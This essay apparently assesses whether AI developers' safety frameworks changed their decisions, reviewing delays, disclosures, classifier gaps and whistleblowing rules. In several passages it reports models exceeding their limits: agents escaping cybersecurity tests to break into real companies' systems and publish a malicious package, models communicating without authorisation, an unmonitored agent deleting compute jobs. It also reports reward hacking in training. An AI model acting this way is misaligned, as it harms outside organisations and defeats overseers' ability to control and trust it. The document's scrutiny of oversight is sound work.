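The most plausible rival explanation is that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had become more worried. The first part of his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), gave two reasons for slowing down in September: AI was speeding up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is meant to detect the first of these, so the same facts could have both alarmed Amodei and triggered the framework, and evidence about them can't separate the two explanations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s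 Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by pressures that aren't obvious.

Anthropic also paused general releases, delaying some launches, because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". This pause is more closely related to the RSP than the training delay is. In the RSP, Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its first ones against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. If the new models' classifiers fell short of that promise, Anthropic needed better ones to comply with the RSP. But Amodei did not specify the kind of misuse, and he presents the company's actions as voluntary.

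Anthropic also delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. This may have slowed the company's research, because its staff rely heavily on such models. Anthropic already had a review process for internal deployment, which it described in its August Risk Report, so a routine check could have caused the delay.

For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Version 3.4 contains no waiting period, and Amodei presents this one as an experiment. He wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the offer wholly inadequate. If six more generations of models were enough to reach a dangerous level, as he assumes, the waits would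 total 84 days.

The AI Futures Project is more positive. It estimates that if Anthropic kept to the wait throughout a rapid takeoff in AI capabilities, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. By that measure, the short wait could matter more than the six-week training delay. However, most of the sacrifice is still to come, and Anthropic can still drop the experiment.

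### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards before the company releases a model with "High" capability. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry. It activated the safeguards as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity for the first time. It launched the model in its own coding products before making it available for use in other companies' software, which probably cost it some early sales. These are the closest parallels to Anthropic's ASL-3 decision, but OpenAI put no figure on the cost in either case.

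OpenAI's clearest delay involved a model whose weights anyone could download. On 11 July 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would miss a launch planned for the following week because it needed more safety tests. Between then and the model's release on 5 August, researchers trained versions of it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even these did not reach High capability.

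Unlike in Anthropic's cases, OpenAI disclosed a launch plan when it announced the delay. However, Altman did not cite a clause of the framework. OpenAI had already postponed the model once for other reasons, and Kimi K2, a strong Chinese competitor, came out the day he announced the delay, so the company may also have wanted time to improve its product.

Google DeepMind's best-known case is weaker evidence. In May 2025 Google said it was taking extra time for safety evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its model that reasons for longer, and would give it to trusted testers first. Google released Deep Think to subscribers in August and reported that the model had reached an early-warning level for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google didn't say when it would otherwise have launched the model or what the wait cost. Deep Think was expensive to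 run, which is another reason to launch slowly.

### Restrictions that the US government imposed or requested

Government intervention in 2026 led to larger and more visible restrictions than most of these voluntary decisions did. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare described both events in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

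Anthropic lost 19 days of sales when it withdrew the models to comply with an outside body's order, and it restored them when the restriction ended. No public record yet shows a safety framework causing a decision this clearly. The cause is less clear in the GPT-5.6 case, because OpenAI was responding to a request it could in principle have refused, and its own concerns about the model may have made it easier to agree.

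These interventions also make later voluntary decisions harder to interpret. An executive order in June called for a voluntary arrangement that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. A developer that postpones a launch may therefore be waiting for officials instead of following its framework. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the arrangement, so this is hard to check.

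| Decision | What the developer gave up | Stated reason | Did its framework require it? | Remaining explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic activates ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | Computing power and some legitimate requests | It could not rule out serious help with biological weapons | Yes | Leaders' caution; industry practice |
| Google takes extra time over Deep Think, May to August 2025 | Unknown | More safety evaluations | No clause cited | High running costs; unfinished product |
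| OpenAI delays its downloadable model, July 2025 | About three weeks | More safety tests | No clause cited | Competition; unfinished product |
| OpenAI treats models as High, from July 2025 | Some early sales; no figure given | Precaution | Yes, once it treated them as High | Leaders' caution; industry practice |
| Anthropic limits Mythos Preview, April 2026 | General sales, for four months by Amodei's count | The model's hacking ability | No | Capacity shortage; publicity; leaders' caution |
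| Anthropic withdraws two models, June 2026 | 19 days of sales | Government order | No | None needed |
| OpenAI limits first release of GPT-5.6, 2026 | Wider sales at launch | Government request | No clause cited | OpenAI's own caution |
| Anthropic pauses some training and tests, summer 2026 | Several weeks of riskier training; work by about 150 product engineers | Better monitoring and test environments | No clause cited | The hacking incidents |
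| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning, summer 2026 | Two weeks | Its agents hacked Hugging Face | No clause cited | The hacking incident |
| Anthropic keeps Model 2 internal, August 2026 | Possible sales | None reported | Probably not | Cost; small improvement; competitive advantage |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026 | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment | Probably not | Leaders' caution; reputation; politics; ordinary scheduling |
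| Anthropic pauses general releases, November 2026 | Some launch dates | Inadequate misuse classifiers | Unclear; no clause cited | Leaders' caution; reputation; government pressure |
| Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait, November 2026 | Two weeks of some research uses per frontier model | A first step towards a speed limit on AI improving itself | No | Support for proposed legislation; reputation |

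## Developers' published reviews of their own conduct

Anthropic has published a good deal about requirements it missed and mistakes it made, but hardly anything about plans it changed or dropped because of its framework. Its reviews of its own conduct are more believable than launch announcements, because a company has little reason to invent failures. Most of these reviews concern compliance. When they contain evidence about whether the framework changed a decision, it is usually in a detail the company mentioned for some other reason.

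### Anthropic's first year under its policy

In October 2024 Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short of the letter of its policy. It had finished a round of evaluations three days late. Its teams had also left out of their tests some basic elicitation techniques, which draw out a model's best performance so that testers don't underestimate it. The missing techniques included chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before answering, and best-of-N, in which testers take the best of several attempts. Anthropic had also replaced the policy's placeholder tests of autonomy with ones it considered better, although an ambiguous clause could be read as requiring it to update the policy too. Finally, its methods could not reliably establish a forecasting buffer.

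Anthropic judged that all four issues posed minimal risk, and it dealt with most of them by changing the rules. It doubled the interval between evaluations, clarified the ambiguous clause and noted the problem with the buffer in the new policy. Elicitation was the only issue for which it mainly changed its own practice, by tracking the gaps systematically. Anthropic concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and that it needed a better process for tracking compliance.

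The late evaluations provide a little evidence about whether the framework affected Anthropic's conduct. Anthropic explained that its teams had used the extra days to improve their elicitation, so they put the quality of the tests ahead of the deadline. But they finished within three days of it, which suggests they were not ignoring it. The elicitation gaps could have mattered more, because a model that underperforms in testing may stay below its threshold, and the framework then requires nothing further of the developer. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate of the model's capabilities was low.

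None of the four items involved a product team that had to delay a launch, so the review doesn't show whether any release would have gone differently without the policy.

### What the Risk Reports disclose about decisions

Version 3.4 of the RSP requires Anthropic to review its own conduct regularly in Risk Reports, which must cover changed practices, decisions about internal deployment and missed Roadmap goals. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic reserved section 6.4 for part of this review. It said the section would generally address its decisions "to continue or discontinue our development and deployment of increasingly capable models", changes to the Roadmap and any goals it had missed.

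Anthropic then wrote that it had nothing to review because this was its first Risk Report. That was fair for the Roadmap, which was new, but Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 that same month. It could have explained there its original plans for the model and what, if anything, its safety staff had changed.

Anthropic disclosed more in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company did not plan to release Model 2 but was not broadly slowing development. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic reviewed Model 2 before deploying it internally. The review was much shorter than one for a public release and consisted mostly of discussions among key staff. As a precaution, Anthropic first deployed the model only in parts of the company with better controls.

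The decision to limit Model 2's use at first had a condition attached, which makes it more useful evidence than a risk rating. But the research teams' plan from before the review is missing. The review may have changed nothing if they had always intended to start small, whereas if they had expected to use Model 2 everywhere from the first day, they gave something up by accepting the limit.

Anthropic also disclosed that it had restarted part of a training run. It had meant to teach a model to report its own bad behaviour, but because of a bug, the training data also taught it to behave badly. Fixing the bug largely corrected the problem. Anthropic still went back to a point before the error for the model that became Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing "an abundance of caution" rather than a requirement of its policy.

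Among other changes, Anthropic reported that in May it had rewritten its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which it said was meant to track the threat better. The threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that Anthropic now thinks its models may give the relevant attackers significant uplift, but that they don't meet the new threshold.

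Under the old wording, Anthropic might have had to declare the threshold crossed and apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses. It may have been doing much of this already, since Mowshowitz describes its biology classifiers for its strongest models as draconian. Without knowing what the safety team would have required under the old wording, an outsider can't tell whether the new wording spared the company any work.

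The August report also contains rare evidence of internal disagreement. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to its Slack channels, internal documents and code, and had the model check whether a draft section misrepresented or left out what the company knew. Anthropic published the model's output, which described the decision to raise the misalignment rating as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. The output also criticised one passage as more reassuring than the full record supported, and Anthropic agreed that the criticism was fair.

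An Anthropic model reviewed a draft of the company's assessment of AI models and, in 24 minutes, found a dispute that staff had not described in it. Although a model is an odd choice to review its own maker's assessment, the finding suggests that Anthropic's ordinary messages contain the kind of evidence needed to judge what a developer would have decided without a safety framework. The dispute was about a rating, however, not about whether to release a model.

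### Goals that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic also reviews its conduct in the update log of its Frontier Safety Roadmap. In October 2026 it retired a goal about upholding Claude's constitution, the document that describes how its models should behave. In its account of that goal, Anthropic said it had checked a representative sample of its training data and rewards against the constitution. The check found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, so the company stopped running it routinely.

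This is modest evidence that the Roadmap had an effect. Anthropic seems to have done the work because of the public goal and dropped it after finding that it added nothing. If so, the framework changed what staff did without making the models safer.

Other entries suggest that Anthropic did less than it had planned when staff had more pressing work. It tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models, but less extensively than it had intended. In its project on isolated computing environments, it built prototypes but did not focus on matching physical security controls, "in favor of other work". It still judged that it had broadly achieved the substance of that goal. A stricter grader might have disagreed, and the log doesn't include the internal discussion behind the grade.

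### The contractor filter gap

Anthropic's most serious disclosure in August was that its biological-weapons classifiers had not blocked anything on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. This lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026.

About 50,000 people had this access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these contractors, and Anthropic wrote that many vendors lacked screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about. The Next Web reported that the vast majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations instead of just rating a fixed set of answers.

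The cause was a software flag intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody at Anthropic received a record of the conversations the classifiers would otherwise have flagged.

Anthropic still had the transcripts and used Claude Sonnet 5 to search every message people sent through the platforms in the affected period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, working on the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from red-teaming exercises, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the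 conversations were short.

The search could have missed an attacker working as a red-teamer. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and a red-teaming job would have been ideal cover for questions about weapons. Staff read only about 8% of the red-teaming transcripts that the model had flagged.

Anthropic also revised its February assessment, which had rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It now says the risk at that time was low, because the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". That report listed the manual vetting of users exempt from Anthropic's classifiers as a protection, but tens of thousands of people whom Anthropic had not vetted were in practice exempt. METR (2026) had already questioned a different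 part of the report, writing that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on automated research if it had seen only the published evidence.

Whether the gap breached the RSP depends on whether the policy's exception for internal use and sufficiently trusted users covers these contractors. The exception seems unlikely to cover them, because the vendors' screening was often weak and the flag had disabled part of the monitoring.

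The gap reduces the size of the best-documented effect of a safety framework. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because its policy required them, but for eleven months the classifiers did not cover a large group of contractors. There is no sign that anyone chose to exempt the contractors for commercial reasons. A go/no-go record from May 2025 would presumably have listed the classifiers as active, and the people who signed it would have believed this. Measuring what a framework changed therefore requires checking the systems as well as the decision.

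The public may know about the gap because of the RSP's reporting requirement. But Anthropic said it discloses such failures partly to get other developers to check for the same ones, so it might have published this one without the requirement.

### The review of 141,006 test runs

On 23 July 2026 Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for escapes, two days after OpenAI disclosed that the models behind the Hugging Face attack had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it had reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, across six runs, in which models had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

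The tests took place in environments belonging to Irregular, which runs evaluations for Anthropic. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies meant that they did. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real and carried on. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real.

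The earliest incident dated from April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It acknowledged that it could have found the problem sooner by monitoring in real time or by reading transcripts and network logs more thoroughly.

The RSP has no hacking threshold, so these incidents provide little evidence about whether Anthropic complied with it. According to the timeline, a competitor's disclosure prompted the search. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the RSP would have led it to search that month.

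Anthropic learned of other failures by luck. In April, it learned from an outside tip that contractors had obtained a key that gave them access to Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, describes how an unmonitored AI agent deleted many computing jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Staff found out only because the jobs were gone. A company can review only the failures it has noticed, so the published list is probably incomplete. Anthropic made a similar point about the classifier gap, saying it made other unknown problems more likely.

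Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, had asked Anthropic for more information about the test incidents. In a follow-up letter, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not fully told him which period and models the 141,006 runs covered, or whether it could now affirm that there had been only three incidents. He also asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual activity before 23 July. That last question is the most relevant to decisions, because there would be a choice to examine if someone raised a concern and the tests continued, whereas the incidents show poor monitoring if nobody noticed anything.

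OpenAI has disclosed a missed warning of this kind. According to Casar, the company acknowledged that an internal team had seen its models communicating without authorisation in late May, but that nobody escalated its significance. OpenAI later quarantined the research model at the centre of the incident and put its largest planned frontier training run on hold while it checked its safeguards. By mid-August it had disclosed two more cases of models escaping their tests.

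OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident comes closer to providing the evidence needed for a counterfactual review, because it identifies a moment when staff could have acted and a planned training run that the company then put on hold. But the attack on another company is enough to explain the hold, whatever OpenAI's framework called for.

### Costly decisions disclosed months later

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, describes several sacrifices that the company had not announced at the time. In February, it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview because staff had seen signs of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to earn rewards without doing the task. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one, and adding excessive caveats to exploit a reward for honesty.

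In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month. It had been creating environments faster than it could check them. Some training runs had also accidentally exposed the model's private reasoning to the reward process, which could teach a model to hide its reasoning. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults and reinstated them only after fixing them.

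Anthropic did not disclose these decisions until August, which counts against the idea that it made them to improve its reputation. Reputation could still explain why it published them then, when it was under criticism. Ordinary engineering is a stronger rival explanation, because a model that cheats in training is a worse product and an unsolvable task wastes computing power. Anthropic did not cite the RSP as the reason for either decision.

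The August account also dates the transfer of about 150 product engineers. Anthropic moved them as part of a security drive that began in early April, and by early summer most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. The transfer therefore wasn't a response to the hacking incidents, which Anthropic discovered in July.

Anthropic attributed the drive to its security team, which had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. The RSP may also have played a part, since broad security improvement was one of the goals on Anthropic's Roadmap. Messages from early April could show whether anyone cited the Roadmap when asking for the engineers, or whether the security team would have got them without it.

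### Breaches that outsiders alleged

Outsiders have made some accusations of non-compliance, including one about the timing of Anthropic's risk analysis for Mythos Preview. Version 3.0 of the RSP required Anthropic to publish a discussion of risks when it publicly deployed a significantly more capable model. It also had to publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic deployed Mythos Preview internally on 24 February and published its analysis on 7 April, 42 days later.

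*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a forum post, argues that Anthropic probably broke the rule on public deployment. Some partners had been using Mythos for several weeks before 7 April. In the system card, Anthropic appeared to treat its limited release to selected organisations as a deployment that triggered the rule. The post finds no principled reason why the partners' earlier access shouldn't have triggered it too.

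The author is less sure about the 30-day rule. The 30 days began only when Anthropic determined that the model met the condition, and the policy set no deadline for doing so. Anthropic rated the risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models", and readers can disagree about whether that increase is significant.

In the comments, the main defence came from a man who does not work at Anthropic. He argued that a public deployment naturally means one that the general public can use, and that the passage in the system card might have been left over from when Anthropic planned a general release. Another commenter replied that Anthropic shouldn't be able to rely on this defence, because it keeps making ambiguous commitments and then retreating to the narrowest reading. In May, Anthropic revised its rules on updates about individual models.

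If Anthropic did draft the system card for a general release, as claimed in the defence, the early drafts would provide the evidence of the original launch plan that is missing from the Mythos case. The post also quotes Anthropic's admission that it "was not aware of the level of risk" when it first deployed the model internally. The 24-hour review before wide internal use apparently did not reveal that risk, and the fuller analysis came too late to influence the decision.

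Google faced a similar complaint in 2025. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March, describing the release as experimental, and published a model card, a short document on the model and its testing, about three weeks later. Critics, including 60 British parliamentarians who signed an open letter that August, accused Google of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul. As with Mythos, whether it did largely depends on what counts as a release. Google evidently did not require the card to be published before launch, so the duty to publish it did not delay the model, though Google's internal safety tests might have.

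### A retrospective review of the counterfactual

None of these reviews starts from what the developer had planned. An independent panel could conduct one that does. The panel should include someone who has run product launches, because a safety specialist could mistake an ordinary delay for a sacrifice made for safety. The company could pay for the work, but it should not choose the cases or edit the findings. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can already request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, although it had not requested one for the August report.

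The panel would begin with a full list of releases, internal deployments and large training runs from a fixed period, perhaps two years. The list needs to include internal deployments because some models, such as Model 2, are never released publicly. The panel would examine every case in which a model came near a threshold, plus a random sample of the others to show how often the framework made no difference.

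For each case, the panel would collect the plan as it stood before anyone raised a safety objection, including early drafts of the system card. It would then list every later change to the date, the safeguards or the people with access. The panel should finish this timeline before interviewing anyone, because people who know how a decision turned out often remember it as inevitable.

Interviewers would speak to commercial and safety staff separately and first ask both groups why the outcome differed from the plan. They would wait until afterwards to mention a framework clause and ask what would have happened without it. Product managers may be reluctant to admit that they would have launched with weaker safeguards, and safety staff may exaggerate the influence of rules they helped to write. The most credible answers will therefore be those that go against these biases, such as a product manager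 saying that the clause stopped her from launching in March, or a safety engineer saying that his team would have built the classifiers anyway.

Then, before discussing the case with the others, each panel member would estimate how likely it is that the company would have decided differently without the framework. The panel would remove confidential product details and publish the full range of estimates for every case, including cases where the framework had no apparent effect.

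For the launch of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the panel would look for product plans from before October 2024, when Anthropic published its outline of the ASL-3 safeguards. It would ask product staff what protections they had expected to need for a model whose danger was uncertain. If the early plans already included strong classifiers, the panel would need to look at plans from before the first policy in 2023.

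Even a good panel would find it hard to separate the framework's effect from the effect of its adopters' own caution. Employees who have worked under a policy for years may not know what they would have thought without it, and its strongest critics may have left, so the panel should interview former staff too. The panel would also depend on the records the company had kept. Anthropic could search the contractors' conversations because it still had the transcripts, but it can't confirm why the unmonitored agent deleted those jobs because it has no monitoring record. If product teams overwrite their launch plans whenever a date moves, a panel in 2028 will have the same difficulty confirming the reasons for decisions that developers are making now.

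## Insider accounts, whistleblower reports and compelled documents

Holden Karnofsky has made the clearest public statement that a safety framework changed what a developer did. He led the rewriting of Anthropic's RSP and made the claim in an essay defending the rewrite. Employees can also report problems confidentially, and courts and regulators can make companies hand over documents. So far, these reports and documents have revealed more about violations of rules than about rules that changed a company's plans.

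### Karnofsky's account

Karnofsky helped METR develop and pitch the idea of these policies in 2023. He began advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted the RSP and joined full-time in January 2025, reporting to the Responsible Scaling Officer. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published in February 2026, he writes that Anthropic's models are harder to jailbreak for a few especially dangerous uses than they would have been without "something very much like the RSP".

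Anthropic's researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the RSP created pressure to resist jailbreaks, but Karnofsky puts more weight on how the policy helped with coordination. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers, and keep those systems running smoothly and cheaply. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests had triggered the classifiers, decide who deserved an exemption, and get partners that offer Claude on their own platforms to run the same protections. These people had different managers and priorities, and they didn't all agree about what was dangerous. Because the RSP made the goal explicit, the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with people in many departments and had a say in decisions that might weaken the protections. Karnofsky thinks that without the RSP, some teams would have cared about jailbreaks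 and others wouldn't, and protection would have been weak because so many things have to go right.

The threat of a pause seems to have contributed little to the policy's influence. Karnofsky thinks the policy influenced staff mostly because they knew that leaders had publicly declared a goal, and that anyone who endangered it would meet resistance and might have to answer to senior management. He doesn't think the old RSP made people sacrifice all their other objectives.

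He also describes a smaller effect. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it published a report on why it considered them sufficient. Staff who later discussed loosening a classifier or granting an exemption often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the report's next update.

Karnofsky says the policy led Anthropic to expand its security work more aggressively and to focus on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how fast data can leave its systems, which slows the theft of very large files. He approves of the expansion but worries that the focus on weights drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected against a wider range of attacks.

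Staff also disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard required. Some thought it had to stop even sophisticated technical employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time they had. Others thought it required less, and he thinks Anthropic probably meets that weaker standard even without the limits on outgoing data. If the second group was right, the framework prompted expensive work that it didn't strictly require.

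The account is most damaging on the next capability thresholds, which covered more serious help with weapons and a dramatic acceleration of AI research. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching them within two years. Most people took the old RSP to require protection against state-backed thieves once they were reached. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide it in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so tightly that it would have a similar effect. Declaring a threshold crossed could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable calls.

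Karnofsky does not believe any frontier company will pause or significantly slow its development on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's RSP. He says a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals for such policies. Anthropic's six-week training delay in November 2026 doesn't clearly contradict him, since it was short and the RSP probably did not require it.

### How much weight it deserves

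Karnofsky saw much of this first-hand, including the coordination he describes, because he advised teams on what they had to do to meet the ASL-3 commitments. His account of why researchers started work on the classifiers is weaker evidence. Anthropic had announced its plans for the classifiers by October 2024 and described an early version in the month he joined full-time, so he may be relying partly on what the researchers told him.

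He also had reasons to give this account. The new policy replaced the implied promise to pause with a Roadmap of public goals, and his account supports that change. He credits public goals with getting the classifiers built, which suggests a Roadmap would work, and he says the threat of a pause distorted risk assessments, which would justify dropping it. He is also married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so his household has a large stake in the company's reputation.

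Some of his admissions don't help his case, which makes them more credible. He is unsure whether resistance to jailbreaks was worth the energy it took, and he accepts responsibility for overemphasising the security of model weights. He concedes that nobody yet knows whether the Roadmap will be as powerful as the old commitments.

Anthropic makes the same claim in its announcement of version 3.0, writing that the RSP "did incentivize us to develop stronger safeguards". This adds little to Karnofsky's testimony, because he led the work that the announcement describes. More usefully, Anthropic adds that it was able to introduce the ASL-3 safeguards "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company".

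Karnofsky's claim would be easier to assess if he had named a case, such as a launch that waited for a classifier, a customer who was refused an exemption, or a manager who wanted to spend the money elsewhere. His wording also leaves room for other causes, since "something very much like the RSP" could include a firm internal order from the chief executive. He answers that blocking a few rare and dangerous requests is an odd goal for a business, and that other company-wide projects usually have a commercial reason.

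Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that someone in Karnofsky's position would write this essay if the policy had made the difference, and a 20% chance if it hadn't. These numbers are invented, but they seem reasonable for a well-informed witness with an interest in the outcome. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a reader who initially put the probability that the policy made the difference at 20% would raise it to 43%. That conclusion would apply only to the strength of the classifiers, since Karnofsky doesn't claim that the RSP changed the date of any release.

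The time he says the revision took may be better evidence that the policy constrained the company. He started pushing for it in February 2025, and the process, which he calls very long and effortful, took a year. He mentions this to rebut the charge that Anthropic can revise its commitments whenever it likes. Staff would hardly have worked so long to change a document that everyone ignored, though concern about how outsiders would react may have caused much of the delay.

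### Critics and other insiders

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Karnofsky posted his essay, disputed the success story in the comments. He estimated that someone could get past the protections of almost any model in about ten hours, which would hardly slow down a serious attempt to build a biological weapon. Another commenter pointed out that Habryka's example involved a chemical weapon, which the ASL-3 protections did not cover at the time, and one of the testers behind the example confirmed this. The testers had later got past the biological filters too, but that took them around 40 hours, and the weakness was fixed after they reported it. Habryka accepted that he might be wrong.

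This exchange is about whether the protections were adequate. If Habryka is right about the ten hours, they did less good, but the RSP may still have led Anthropic to build protections it would not otherwise have built.

His other objection is more directly relevant to Karnofsky's testimony. Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company, and that some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't secure their models against state-backed hackers. One employee, Evan Hubinger, had written that the conditions for a pause were very clear. Hubinger replied that he had been describing what the policy said, not claiming that Anthropic would never change it.

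If many employees believed in the pause while the man responsible for revising the policy did not, their belief could have had some of the effects that Karnofsky attributes to publicly declared goals. An engineer who thinks a missing classifier could halt the next model will probably treat building it as urgent, whatever the leadership privately intends. Version 3.0 removed at least most of the basis for that belief. If Anthropic's teams now let safety work slip more often than they did in 2025, the old promise probably mattered more than Karnofsky thinks.

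Accounts also differ on why Anthropic revised the policy. Karnofsky says he was mainly correcting design flaws. Chris Painter of METR, who reviewed an early draft, told TIME that Anthropic believed it had to move into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models, according to an extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). These explanations overlap, since the flaw that troubled Karnofsky most was a set of requirements Anthropic could not have met in time. Whatever the reason, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic still mostly reports on itself.

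People who leave a company have less reason to defend its policy. WDBO reported in 2026 that an Anthropic researcher had resigned because he thought the company and its competitors were not developing AI responsibly. A general complaint like this is evidence about a company's culture, but it doesn't help much in determining whether the company would have made different decisions without its safety framework. A former product manager who remembered either having to move a launch because of the RSP or never hearing anyone mention it would be a better witness.

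Contracts may keep insiders quiet. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns. That promise doesn't cover ordinary confidentiality obligations. A former employee can call a decision reckless without revealing any secrets, but to show that a framework delayed a product, she would probably have to disclose the original launch plan.

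### How Anthropic's reporting channel works

Anthropic has a separate channel for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin group that campaigns for better protection of insiders, says Anthropic published the channel's rules in December 2025 and was the second major AI company to do so, after OpenAI. AIWI called the policy partial because other kinds of violations are covered by documents that Anthropic had not published.

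Anthropic employees can report under their own names or anonymously through software from an outside company, NAVEX. Reports usually go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who in December 2025 was Jared Kaplan. Version 3.4 also requires an alternative channel that includes at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If a report is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Under the December 2025 rules, such complaints went to Anthropic's president.

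Anthropic must then investigate promptly, correct any problem it confirms, and document both the report and its findings. The RSP makes the officer responsible for addressing reports and does not require an independent investigator. This is awkward because the officer also interprets the policy and approves releases. If an employee thinks the officer misread a clause, the officer may also decide whether that reading was a breach, unless the employee complains about the officer personally. The RSP has no special route for complaints about the chief executive, who sits on the board himself.

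The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including those Anthropic could not substantiate. If Anthropic confirms a report and finds a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may choose to tell the public. The RSP does not require it to send these updates to the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

In March 2026 Anthropic posted a revised version of the rules, which added recipients and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might violate the RSP. These informal inquiries could be better evidence than the formal reports of whether the RSP changed a decision. A product manager might ask whether a launch plan would break a clause, hear that it would, and change the plan. There would be no breach to report, but the question and the two versions of the plan would come close to an override record. Anthropic has not said whether it keeps records of these inquiries.

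### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) divides reports into misconduct and AI safety concerns. Intentional violations of the company's safety policies count as misconduct. An investigator gathers documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether someone broke a rule. OpenAI aims to update the person who made the report within 30 days.

OpenAI classes failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework as a safety concern. It prefers staff to raise these concerns in ordinary discussions, but they can also go to the Compliance team, anonymously if they choose. Compliance consults experts and may pass the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee. It may also conclude that the right people have already made the decision. OpenAI states that this process "is not considered a formal investigation", so a suspected accidental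 breach of the framework gets a weaker inquiry than a report of a fraudulent expense claim.

This weaker process could still produce more useful evidence than Anthropic's. Compliance has to find out whether the right people made the decision and whether they had enough information. A file recording the findings would name the decision-makers and describe what they knew, even if nobody had broken a rule. OpenAI doesn't publish such files.

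Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised an earlier version of OpenAI's reporting system because it sent reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. It added that most OpenAI staff can be fired at will and could lose large payouts.

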